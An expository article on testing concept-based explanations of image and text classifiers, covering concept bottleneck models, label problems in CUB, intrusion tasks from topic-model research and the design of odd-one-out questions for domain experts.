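# Odd-one-out tests of concept-based explanations with domain experts

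## Concept-based explanations and the problem of missing labels

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output using properties that people have names for. If a classifier labels a photograph of a skin lesion "melanoma", the explanation might list "irregular streaks" and "blue-whitish veil". A common alternative is a heatmap, which colours the pixels that influenced the output most, but the viewer has to guess which property of the highlighted area mattered.

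Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe an experiment that compared heatmaps with concept-based explanations. Researchers trained classifiers on pictures with a caption printed at the bottom, so that some models came to depend on the caption and others on the object. Fifty crowdworkers then had to work out which of the two each model depended on. With heatmaps, 52% got it right, which is close to chance, whereas nearly everyone did with a measure of how much each concept mattered. But the experimenters had made the pictures and knew both concepts in advance. Most users of a model don't know the concepts in advance, and a named concept can be wrong. For example, an explanation may list a blue-whitish veil when the lesion has none.

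### From image to concept scores to class

The plainest design is the concept bottleneck model, an older idea that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived for modern neural networks. It has two parts. A network $g$ takes the image $x$ and outputs one number per concept, the concept score, which states how strongly that concept is present. A second part $f$ receives those scores and nothing else, and outputs the class, so the whole prediction is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. For bird photographs $f$ was a weighted sum. Each class $k$ has a weight $w_{kj}$ for each concept $j$, the model computes

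$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j$$

from the concept scores $s_j$ and a constant $b_k$, and the class with the largest total wins. (For knee x-rays Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network in place of the sum.)

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a small bottleneck model that separates Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow by six concepts: warm-coloured eyebrow, warm-coloured chest, plain sides, crested head, white throat and striped chest. In an example with invented weights for two of these concepts, striped chest has a weight of +2, warm-coloured eyebrow has a weight of −1.5, and a positive total means Savannah sparrow. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 2 × 0.9 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 1.5, so the model answers Savannah sparrow. If the network misses the stripes and outputs 0.1 instead of 0.9, the total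 drops to −0.1 and the answer changes to Le Conte's sparrow. Bogani and colleagues illustrate their model with the same kind of failure, in which a missed striped chest leads to the wrong species. A user who notices the error can switch the concept on by hand and get the right species.

To train such a model, developers need images that carry concept labels as well as class labels. Two other approaches avoid most of that labelling. One looks for concepts in an already trained network. To find the concept "striped", for example, a researcher collects images with and without stripes, records the network's internal activations on each, and fits a flat boundary between the two groups. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, called a concept activation vector, represents "striped", and an image scores highly if its activations point that way. The other approach lets the network find its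 own concepts during training, without any examples. These concepts have no names, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) points out that users have to work out what each one means.

The other route requires no manual labeling. It uses a vision-language model such as CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions to represent both as vectors in the same space. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model writes a list of concepts, CLIP encodes each concept and the image as vectors, and the dot product of the two vectors serves as the concept score.

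### What labels allow, and why they are often missing

Ground-truth attributes are human-made labels that record which concepts are present in each input or class. With them, a tester can measure concept accuracy, the share of the model's concept predictions that match the labels. Koh and colleagues reported about 97% on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. This figure slightly overstates how well the model recognizes concepts, because only about one label in ten is positive and a model that marked every concept absent would reach roughly 90%.

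Concept labels can expose failures that class accuracy hides. Selvaraj and colleagues tested CLIP's concept scores on CUB and found that a classifier built on them identified the species correctly 75.84% of the time, but concept accuracy was 24.43%. CLIP tended to attribute the bird's main colour to other body parts. They used all 312 of the dataset's attributes, whereas Koh and colleagues used 112, so the two concept accuracies are not directly comparable.

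Class accuracy can't replace the missing number either. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the learned concept layer with random numbers, which made the concept scores meaningless, and still got competitive class accuracy. Enough random mixtures of a network's activations preserve the information in them, and the final classifier can learn to undo the mixing.

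So labels matter, but they take a lot of work to collect. The full CUB attribute set takes 11,788 × 312 judgements, about 3.7 million, which the dataset's makers got from crowdworkers, one worker per image. This is harder to do in medicine. Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis*, note that clinical concepts are subtle and that experts often disagree about them and have little time. Of the four medical datasets they used, two have concept labels, and one of those, PH2, holds only 200 skin images. For the other two, 7,818 skin images and 7,135 chest x-rays, they could report only how well the model predicted the diagnosis. They took the competitive results there as a sign that the model had learned meaningful concepts, but that doesn't follow, given how well random concepts can perform.

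Even expert labels can be incomplete. In the knee x-ray collection that Koh and colleagues used, radiologists graded most of the concepts only for participants who at some point showed definite arthritis in at least one knee. For everyone else, the researchers entered zero, which treats ungraded concepts as absent.

The same gap is much wider when software does the labelling. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model with 33,732 concept labels, which an annotator model assigned across a training corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens (word fragments). The annotator's own training data listed only the concepts present in each passage, never those absent from it. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) illustrates what can go wrong when developers treat unlabelled concepts as absent. There an object detector checked each training image only for concepts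 tied to its class, and the training procedure counted all other concepts as absent. In an audit of a high-scoring sample of those other concepts, 72.9% were judged to be present in the image.

### Labels for the species, not the photograph

CUB does have labels, and researchers use it more than any other image collection to test concept bottleneck models. But in the commonly used version, the labels apply to whole species rather than individual photographs. Koh and colleagues found the crowdworkers' judgements noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labelled "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label, even one where a branch hides the wings. They then dropped concepts shared by fewer than ten species, which cut the list from 312 to 112.

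*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species labels and the original per-image labels agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Bird parts hidden in the image explain some, but not most, of the disagreement. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the crowdworker saw a concept that the species label marks as absent, for instance because only males of the species have it.

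This makes high concept accuracy on CUB hard to interpret. A model that recognises the species and looks up its list of concepts gets 100% without checking for any of them in the photograph, whereas a model that reported exactly what the crowdworkers saw in each photograph would get about 82%. Saralajew and colleagues trained and tested a standard bottleneck model on each kind of label, and it reached 94.8% on species labels and 80.2% on per-image labels. They conclude that scores far above 82% must come from cues to the species. The argument seems broadly right, but the 82% is imprecise because the per-image labels also contain mistakes. Agreement rises only to 84% among labels that the crowdworkers marked as certain, which suggests that doubtful cases are not the main cause of the disagreement, though crowdworkers can be wrong even when they are certain.

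### What testers can measure without labels

Several tests need no concept labels. Completeness measures how much of a model's performance the concept scores can account for. Yeh and colleagues define it for a set of concepts as

$$\eta = \frac{a_c - a_r}{a_f - a_r}$$

where $a_f$ is the accuracy of the full model, $a_c$ the best accuracy that any classifier can reach from the concept scores alone, and $a_r$ the accuracy of random guessing. If the model is right 80% of the time, the scores alone allow 72% and guessing gives 0.5%, completeness is 71.5/79.5, or about 0.9. The measure can fall off sharply. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs whether an odd number of $m$ independent coin flips came up heads. With all $m$ flips as concepts completeness is 1, and with any one flip missing it is 0.

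The formula for completeness does not use the concepts' names. Swapping the names "striped chest" and "white throat" throughout the model would leave completeness unchanged, but every explanation that used either name would then describe the wrong feature.

In a masking test, the tester blurs the part of the image where a concept ought to be and checks whether the concept's score falls. Saralajew and colleagues did this with a concept embedding model, a variant of the bottleneck design that gives the final classifier a richer internal code. Blurring the relevant body part lowered the concept score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random patch. Sinha and Zhang describe similar findings in earlier work, where models continued to score concepts after testers had completely covered the relevant region. Such a small change is evidence against the explanation, since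 the score can hardly come from the part it names. A large drop is weaker evidence in the explanation's favor. If the score for "striped chest" collapses when the chest is blurred, the score depends on the chest, but it may come from spots or the shadow of a twig rather than stripes. Masking also requires knowing where each part is, which CUB records but many datasets don't.

A tester can also set a concept's score to zero inside the model and check whether the predicted class changes. This shows whether the model uses the score, but not whether the bird has the feature. All of these tests compare the model with itself or with its own behaviour on an altered image. Checking whether a striped chest is really in the photograph requires a person to look at it, or a label that a person made.

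### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness in medical imaging, using definitions that are also useful in other fields. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a knowledgeable person sees or believes. Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is how well it reflects what the model computed. The paper gives the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information printed in the background of the scan. A heatmap that highlights the printed text is faithful because the text drove the output, but implausible because no radiologist would look for a tumour there.

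Papers use the word "faithful" differently. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful when its scores match the concepts present in the input, and Selvaraj and colleagues use the word in much the same way. This is closer to what Lago and colleagues call plausibility, with ground-truth attributes taking the place of the knowledgeable person.

An explanation is useful if it helps someone do a task better, which only a study with users can establish. In a study by Bogani and colleagues, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. Their accuracy was 76% without help, 81% with the model's answer alone, and 83% with the answer and its concepts. The difference between 81% and 83% was not statistically significant. On the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer, a difference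 that was only just statistically significant.

Completeness and masking provide evidence about faithfulness, and user studies about usefulness. Concept accuracy measures plausibility, but it requires concept labels. Without them, a tester can still ask a limited number of questions of a domain expert, a person trained in the subject of the data. In an odd-one-out question, the expert sees an input with several concepts that the model scored highly and one that it scored low, and picks the one that does not belong without seeing the scores. If the high-scoring concepts are in the input, the low-scoring one should be easy to pick out.

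## Where the test comes from: intruder tasks for topics and for visual concepts

The odd-one-out question comes from research on topic models, programs that sort a large collection of text by subject without being given the subjects in advance. Each topic is a probability distribution over words. A topic about cinema, for instance, gives high probability to "film", "theater" and "director". The model also gives each document a weight for every topic, for how much of the document that topic accounts for.

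Nobody has a correct list of the topics in a newspaper archive, so researchers had no labels to check topic models against. Instead, they compared models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the words of documents it was not trained on. But a model can predict words well with topics that mean nothing to a reader. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) therefore introduced two tasks in which people judge the topics directly.

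### Word intrusion and topic intrusion

In word intrusion, a participant sees six words in random order and picks the one that does not belong. Five are the most probable words of a topic, and the sixth is the intruder. Most people who see "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow" pick "apple", because the rest are animals. If the topic's words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and they find the intruder about one time in six.

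Chang and colleagues drew the intruder at random from words that had low probability in the topic under test, and so were unlikely to fit it, but high probability in some other topic. Without the second condition, people might pick out the intruder just because it was a rare word.

In a topic intrusion task, the participant reads a document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the highest weights for that document, and the fourth, the intruder, is chosen at random from the topics with low weights. If the weights match how people read the document, the intruder should stand out. The chance of guessing correctly is one in four.

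The researchers fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics each, to 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They had removed all proper nouns from the texts because success in early trials depended too much on encyclopedic knowledge. Eight crowdworkers answered each question.

Some wrong answers identified words that the model had put in the wrong topic. One topic had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" as its top words, and seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" instead of the real intruder. In topic intrusion, workers and models agreed well on documents with a narrow subject, such as the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance. They agreed poorly on the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

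The main finding was that models that predicted better did not produce more interpretable topics. The correlated topic model, which can represent topics that tend to occur together, was the best predictor overall. It had the highest likelihood in three of the six combinations of text collection and model size, and in five of the six it ranked the words that occurred higher than the other models did. Yet workers agreed with it least on both tasks. Across all the models, agreement with people tended to fall as likelihood rose.

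The questions themselves may partly explain this. Chang and colleagues suggest that, in word intrusion, the intruder for one topic in a model with correlated topics may come from a closely related topic, which makes it harder to spot. So the result is good evidence that likelihood can't stand in for human judgement, but weaker evidence that the correlated model's topics were really worse.

Topic intrusion has the same form as asking which concept does not fit an image. The photograph replaces the document, the concepts replace the topics, and the concept scores replace the topic weights. Wrong answers are easier to interpret in the image version because a concept such as "striped breast" has a name that an ornithologist already understands. A topic has no name, so the worker has to guess its meaning from eight words, and a wrong answer may mean either that the words made no sense or that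 the topic did not fit.

### Two tests that share a name

In papers on concept-based explanations, "intruder detection" usually means the visual counterpart of word intrusion. The participant sees several images that scored highly for one concept and one that did not, and tries to find the one that does not belong. This example-intruder question differs from an odd-one-out question in what the participant sees and in what a correct answer is evidence for.

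| | Example-intruder question | Odd-one-out question |
|---|---|---|
| What the participant sees | Several examples of one concept and one example from elsewhere | One input, several high-scoring concepts and one low-scoring concept |
| What the participant picks | The example that does not fit the others | The concept that does not fit the input |
| What it measures | Whether the concept is coherent | Whether the explanation of this input is correct |
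| Counterpart in topic models | Word intrusion | Topic intrusion |

A concept can be coherent and still appear in a wrong explanation. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an image classifier that learned its own concepts without labels. The classifier correctly identified a photograph of a turtle, but the active concepts included trucks as well as reptiles and aquatic animals, even though the picture contains no truck. The truck concept counted against the class "turtle", but not enough to change the answer.

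An example-intruder question about the truck concept would not reveal this. Such questions normally use the highest-scoring examples, where the concept is clearest, but an explanation may be for any image. For this concept, those examples may all be trucks, and a picture of a flower would then be easy to find among them. An odd-one-out question about the turtle would list "trucks" among the concepts, and a participant would see at once that it does not belong.

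In *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017) built a topic model to show how far coherence and fit can diverge. They grouped words of similar meaning into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as a topic. One cluster contained "river", "creek", "lake" and "tributary". They compared the cluster model with four other topic models on Associated Press news and on the British National Corpus, a mixture of books, journals, letters and pamphlets.

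To measure coherence they used software, which checks how often the top words of a topic occur near each other in a large body of text. For two words $w_i$ and $w_j$ it computes normalised pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)}$$

where $P(w_i)$ is the share of text passages that contain $w_i$ and $P(w_i, w_j)$ is the share that contain both words. The value is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they only ever occur together. If each word appears in 1% of passages and both appear together in 0.5%, it is log 50 / log 200, or about 0.74. The coherence of a topic combines these values over all pairs of its top words.

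The cluster model had the highest coherence on both collections, 0.18 and 0.17. In topic intrusion, however, crowdworkers found its intruder only 39% of the time on the news and 48% on the mixed corpus, against 25% by chance. Latent Dirichlet allocation, the standard topic model, had slightly lower coherence (0.16 and 0.14), but workers found its intruder 84% and 66% of the time. The correlated topic model had the lowest coherence of all five on the news, 0.07, but workers still found its intruder 64% of the time. The cluster model did badly on topic intrusion because it gave every topic nearly the same weight, so a document's three "best" topics barely outranked the intruder.

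Bhatia and colleagues compared a software measure of coherence with human answers about documents, rather than running both human tests side by side. Their conclusion is still plausible because the word clusters are plainly coherent to a reader. Their topic-intrusion scores also contain some noise, because workers saw only the first three sentences of each document unless they asked for more, and sometimes rejected a topic that fitted a later passage. A test with photographs would avoid this problem, since an expert normally sees the whole image.

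### Word intrusion in specialist text

Software measures of coherence are easy to run, and by 2021 developers of topic models had largely adopted them in place of human tests. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that introduced topic models based on neural networks. All of them claimed better coherence than earlier models, and none included a systematic human evaluation. Hoyle and colleagues then compared an older model with two neural ones, using both software measures and human judgments. The software sometimes scored one model above another when human ratings and word-intrusion answers did not separate them.

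One neural topic in Hoyle and colleagues' paper consists of "spore", "basidia", "spores", "mycologist" and "hyphae". It has a high NPMI and is coherent to someone who studies fungi, but a crowdworker who doesn't know the word "basidia" may pick that word as the intruder. The researchers therefore asked workers to state, with each answer, whether they were familiar with the words.

Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, applied word intrusion to a specialist subject, using 16,917 articles published between 1931 and 2017 in eight philosophy of science journals. They fitted six kinds of topic model with about 10, 25 and 50 topics, and recruited ten undergraduate philosophy students with training in the field. Five of the students did the word-intrusion task, answering 330 questions each.

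Each question had four of a topic's top words and one intruder, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The intruder had to rank in the lower half of that topic's words and the top tenth of another topic's, and be about as common in the journals as the other four words. The students agreed with each other on 80.3% of answers on average. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69, so they were mostly responding to the same thing in the words.

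The students' answers did not agree with the software measure of coherence, here $C_V$, a relative of NPMI. Top2Vec had the highest coherence of the six models, between 0.72 and 0.80 depending on the number of topics, but the students found its intruders least often, 69% of the time. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence, 0.52 to 0.62, and the students found 90% of its intruders. Ranking all six models by each measure gives a rank correlation of about −0.6. $C_V$ would therefore have been a poor guide to which topics these students found coherent, but with only six models and wide confidence intervals, this doesn't establish that the two measures are negatively correlated in general.

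The intruders were not equally difficult for every model. Prouteau and colleagues found that accuracy was slightly lower when the intruder was closer in meaning to the topic's top words (a correlation of −0.145). Correcting for this changed the scores a little but not the order of the models. The students also had only partial expertise, and none judged whether a topic fitted an article.

In a second task, the other five students saw eight words and decided whether they came from one topic or two. Prouteau and colleagues chose the most similar pairs of topics for the mixed sets, and agreement was much lower, with a kappa of 0.27. People can find each of two topics coherent and still struggle to tell them apart. This difficulty would affect an odd-one-out question if the intruder were very similar to a listed concept.

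Language models can also take over part of the judging. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) used them to check concepts during the training of a text classifier. One language model reads the ten texts with the strongest values for a concept and describes what they share. Another then highlights the words in other texts that match this description. If the highlighted words differ from those the classifier attached the concept to, training adjusts the concept to make it easier to describe. Like an example-intruder question, this check starts from a concept's strongest examples and tests whether they share something that can be put into words.

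### Example-intruder tests of visual concepts

Human studies of visual concepts mostly examine concepts that a method extracted from a network without labels. Each concept is an unnamed group of image pieces, so the obvious check is whether the pieces share a theme.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, extract concepts from the images that a trained network assigns to one class. They cut the images into crops, record the network's activations for each crop, and collect these as the rows of a matrix $A$. They then look for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

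$$A \approx U W^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and the entry $U_{ij}$ is the score of concept $j$ in crop $i$. If a concept looks muddled, the method splits it into sub-concepts by repeating the procedure at an earlier layer of the network, using only the 10% of crops that score highest on that concept.

Volunteers tested the results by looking for the intruder among five crops, four from one concept and one from a different concept of the same class. Using the same class makes the task harder because participants can't find the intruder by looking for a different kind of picture. Among crops from pictures of chainsaws, for example, the intruder might show a tree trunk or the saw blade. The 36 experts found the intruder 70.2% of the time for concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, and the 37 laypeople 61.1% and 67.0%, all far above the chance level of 20%. Only the laypeople's improvement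 with sub-concepts was statistically significant.

These experts were experts in machine learning, not in the subject of the pictures. Their lead of roughly eight or nine percentage points may reflect practice with this sort of image crop, and it is not evidence of how well a dermatologist would do with concepts from skin images.

Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment that, like an odd-one-out question, started from a single crop. Participants saw the crop with a sub-concept and the broader concept containing that sub-concept, and chose which group suited the crop better. They chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. Because the crop belonged to both groups, neither choice was wrong, and the result shows a preference for narrower groups.

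Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, obtained a higher figure. Their method finds directions in a network's activations that vary strongly across images and affect the output, then splits any direction that mixes unrelated things. For example, the direction for "police van" responded to van tyres and lettering but also to the chests of dogs. Example-intruder tests are well suited to detecting such mixed concepts, because a dog among vans looks like an intruder even when its image scored highly for the concept.

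Graziani and colleagues gave 30 participants a practice example with its answer, then ten questions. Each question contained four images from one concept and an intruder drawn at random from another, with everything masked out except the regions where the concept was most active. Average accuracy was 88%. This is not directly comparable with the 61% to 75% in the *CRAFT* study, because Graziani and colleagues describe no rule that the intruder had to come from the same class, and an intruder from another class can be much easier to spot.

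The same participants named each concept from three masked images, then judged whether the names others had given were right. Agreement was above 91% on every question, but relatively low for concepts from dog breeds, where people disagreed about which animal they were looking at. Everyday knowledge is enough to recognise tyres and zebra stripes, but it is less reliable for dog breeds and far from sufficient for most medical concepts.

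The model with the misplaced truck concept did well in a test of this kind. De Santis and colleagues recruited 72 people, most of them in their twenties, who each answered 18 questions in three tasks. Half the questions used concepts from the new model and half from BotCL, an earlier model that also learns without concept labels. Each question in the intruder task showed five images, exactly one of which was an intruder. Participants who could not decide could answer "None", which counted as wrong. This lowers accuracy compared with a forced choice, where an undecided person who guesses would be right one time in five. The comparison between the models is still fair because the same rule applied to both, and accuracy was up to 25% higher for the new model than for BotCL.

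A participant can answer correctly without understanding the concept. In the paper's sample question, the intruder is the only bird among the five images and also the only animal with a black coat. A participant could pick it for either reason, so the answer would count as correct even if the concept was about colour and the participant thought it was about species.

For datasets with human labels, De Santis and colleagues also matched each learned concept to the closest human attribute and measured how well the two agreed across images. On the CUB bird photographs, the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55, compared with at most 0.37 for BotCL. The new concepts still often differed from the human ones, but some of that difference may be harmless, because a learned concept can be coherent without being on anyone's list of attributes. In an explanation that uses named concepts,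 the same level of disagreement would mean that the name is often wrong for the image.

### Odd-one-out tasks without a correct answer

Psychologists use a similar task for a different purpose. THINGS is a large collection of photographs of everyday objects, and in its triplet task a participant sees three of them and picks the one least like the other two. Given a cat, a lion and a sofa, one person may remove the sofa because it isn't an animal, and another may remove the lion because the other two belong in a living room. Both answers are valid data because no one has planted an intruder.

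Researchers collect many such choices and use them to estimate how similar objects are. Two objects count as similar if people tend to keep them together whatever the third object is. The estimates also show which properties, such as being alive or being made of metal, shape people's judgements. These choices have no correct answer, so there is no accuracy to report, and a chance level of one in three would describe random choices rather than a failed explanation. In an odd-one-out question about a concept-based explanation, the concept scores fix the intended answer before anyone looks at the image, so the expert and the model can disagree.

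## How a question is put together and why the scores are hidden

To build an odd-one-out question, a tester picks an input, runs the model on it and ranks the concepts by score. The tester then lists the top few concepts, adds a low-scoring one as the intruder, shuffles the options and hides the scores.

In an invented example, a model that classifies skin lesions gives one photograph these scores:

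| Concept | What a dermatologist looks for | Concept score | Role in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-whitish veil | A hazy blue-white area over part of the lesion | 0.81 | Listed |
| Irregular streaks | Dark lines of uneven length at the edge | 0.74 | Listed |
| Atypical pigment network | A mesh of brown lines of uneven width | 0.62 | Listed |
| Milia-like cysts | Small, round, white or yellowish spots | 0.04 | Intruder |

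The dermatologist sees the photograph and the four names in random order, and picks the odd one out. If she picks milia-like cysts, she agrees with the model. If she picks irregular streaks, the model may have listed something that the lesion doesn't have. Someone who guesses will pick the cysts 25% of the time.

### Choosing the inputs

A tester who picks the photographs by hand can make almost any model look good. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) describes one precaution against this in an example-intruder test. The researchers used concepts from the first eight neurons of a network and let a random number generator choose the images. All eight participants, three of them domain experts, found every intruder. But the generator chose only from each concept's highest-scoring images, while an odd-one-out test should draw from all the images the model will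 have to explain.

The test includes images the model misclassifies. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed people only images for which the explanation pointed to the same class as the model. This suited their study of how people reason with explanations of different lengths. In a test of whether explanations are correct, a filter like this would remove many of the failures the test is meant to find.

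If misclassified items are rare, a random sample may contain too few to show how well experts do on them. Bogani and colleagues therefore fixed the mix, showing every participant eight items that the model classified correctly and two that it got wrong. This was close to the accuracy of their sparrow model, which was right on 81.4% of test images, but their email model was right on 92.3%. The mix affects the overall score. Suppose experts find the intruder on 90% of correctly classified items and 60% of misclassified ones. Their overall score is 84% if the model classified 80% of the items correctly, and 87.6% if it classified 92% correctly. The tester can report the two groups separately or weight them by how often each occurs in practice.

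*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead kept each system's natural ratio of right to wrong predictions when 32 participants judged three systems that detect anomalies in images. However, the participants mostly saw different images for different systems, so the images may explain part of any difference between systems. A tester comparing two models should use the same photographs for both.

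The test designer must also decide whether to use photographs in which some concepts aren't visible. Bogani and colleagues used only bird photographs that clearly showed all six concepts, because species-level labels can include features that a single photograph doesn't show. This was sensible in a study of whether explanations help people. But it would hide a real fault in an odd-one-out test, where an expert should be able to object when a model lists a striped breast for a bird seen from behind.

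### Whether to show the predicted class

If the screen shows the diagnosis "melanoma", the dermatologist can answer the example question without looking at the lesion. Three of the four concepts are signs of melanoma, while the fourth, milia-like cysts, usually indicates seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. Her answer would show that the explanation fits the diagnosis, but not that it fits the photograph. A wrong diagnosis may also lead her to see features that aren't there. Leaving the diagnosis out is safer, although the three melanoma signs still hint at it, and only choosing a different intruder can fix that.

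### How many options

Each extra option makes a lucky guess less likely, with a chance level of 25% for four options and 12.5% for eight. But people overlook more as lists get longer. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 crowdworkers and gave some of them pictures of scenes, such as bedrooms, with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts to mark as present or absent.

| Concepts in the list | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per image |
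|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |

People given 32 concepts may have been hurrying, since they spent at most 1.4 seconds on each, compared with about 2.2 seconds for people given 8. When asked which length of explanation they preferred, 82% of people chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts in an explanation. A test question should probably have far fewer, because even with eight, the crowdworkers missed more than a quarter of the concepts that were present. An expert who overlooks the streaks will pick them as the odd one out, and the error will be attributed to the model. Dermatologists may well do better on skin lesions than crowdworkers did on bedrooms, and individual results varied widely (the standard deviations were 25 to 29 percentage points). But an expert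 still has to check every option to answer well, and each additional option is another chance to miss a concept that is present.

Longer lists also include concepts that the model ranks lower. If the next concept in the example had a score of 0.35, adding it would make little sense, since many models treat anything below 0.5 as absent. Listing more concepts also makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. If each has an independent 10% chance of being absent from the image, all three listed concepts are right in 73% of four-option questions, but all seven are right in only 48% of eight-option questions. In the remaining questions, an expert will usually find at least two concepts that don't belong and have to choose between them.

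*CLUE* (2024), a paper on uncertainty in language models, describes a test with only two options. The researchers took two concepts from a model's answers to a question, one with high uncertainty and one with low, and asked five crowdworkers which was more relevant to the question. The majority picked the low-uncertainty concept in 91 of 100 cases, compared with the 50 expected by chance. Pairs are quick to judge, but a worker who finds both concepts irrelevant still has to pick one, and that choice counts in the concept's favour.

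### Whether "none" and "cannot tell" count as answers

De Santis and colleagues could count "None" as wrong because every set of images contained an intruder. An odd-one-out question about an explanation may have no real intruder, because the intruder is only a concept that the model scored low, and the model may have missed it. In the example, if the lesion does have milia-like cysts, the right answer is that all four concepts belong.

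"Cannot tell" differs from "none" and applies when, for instance, the photograph is blurred or the expert would want to see the lesion under magnification. An expert who has to choose one of the four will guess in both situations, and a quarter of those guesses will count as agreement with the model. Offering the two as separate answers avoids this, though a busy expert may use "cannot tell" to skip hard questions.

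A tester can also let people tick every concept that applies instead of asking for a single choice. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes such a test, with 80 tasks and three crowdworkers on each. The workers saw ten images and ten concepts, five predicted by a vision-language model and five added at random by the researchers. Of the concepts that workers ticked, 82.8% were the model's, and workers ticked only 7.4% of the random ones. Each list had as many random concepts as predicted ones, so if both percentages count ticks in the same way, workers ticked only about 36% of the model's concepts. That is far above the rate for random concepts, but workers still left most of the model's concepts unticked. A single-choice question can't reveal this, because an expert who picks the intruder may also have doubts about the listed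 concepts. Ticking takes longer, though, and the results depend on how readily each person ticks a box.

### Why the scores are hidden

If the scores were shown next to the names, anyone could answer the example by picking 0.04, without medical training or looking at the photograph. Other cues can reveal the answer just as easily. Bogani and colleagues' interface has no numbers, but it shows detected concepts in blue and undetected ones in grey, so one grey box among three blue ones would identify the intruder. Listing the concepts in order of score or always putting the intruder last would also reveal it. Fel and colleagues randomised the order of presentation across participants in their intruder test. It also helps not to tell experts after each question whether they were right, since they could learn which concepts the model tends to score low.

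Scores can also influence an expert who is trying to judge the image honestly. A dermatologist who is unsure whether a faint bluish patch is a veil may decide that it is once she sees 0.81 beside the concept's name. *Who Goes First?* (2022) found that veterinary radiologists were more likely to agree with an AI system's findings, even wrong ones, when they saw them immediately than when they first had to give a provisional assessment. The radiologists saw findings rather than concept scores, but some of the agreement in a test with visible scores would likewise come from the scores.

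Researchers hid the source of an explanation from clinicians well before concept bottleneck models became popular. Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping*, compared two ways to tell from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient has a condition such as alcohol abuse. One used a neural network that reads the text directly. The other used medical terms that a program had matched to a standard vocabulary. For each of ten conditions, the researchers took the five most influential phrases or terms from each method. Clinicians rated all 100 from 0 (unrelated to the condition) to 3 (a direct indicator). They saw the name of the condition but not which method each phrase came from, so that they would not favour one method. Across 300 ratings, the network's phrases averaged 2.44 and the standard terms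 1.9.

The blinding was probably imperfect, because some of the clinicians could have guessed which method produced which phrase. The network's phrases look like scraps of a doctor's notes ("EtOH abuse with multiple"), the other method's terms are tidy ("Ethanol Measurement"), and the clinicians had all helped to label the notes. An odd-one-out question has less of this problem because all its options come from the same list of concepts. It also requires the dermatologist to decide whether a concept fits one particular lesion, whereas the clinicians judged whether a phrase suits a condition in general, without a patient's notes in front of them.

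### What hiding the scores costs

Because the scores are hidden, the expert doesn't see the explanation as a user would. The question about the skin lesion would look the same if all three listed concepts had scored 0.99. A user might treat 0.99 as near certainty and 0.62 as a reason to look again, and the test doesn't measure whether either reaction would be justified.

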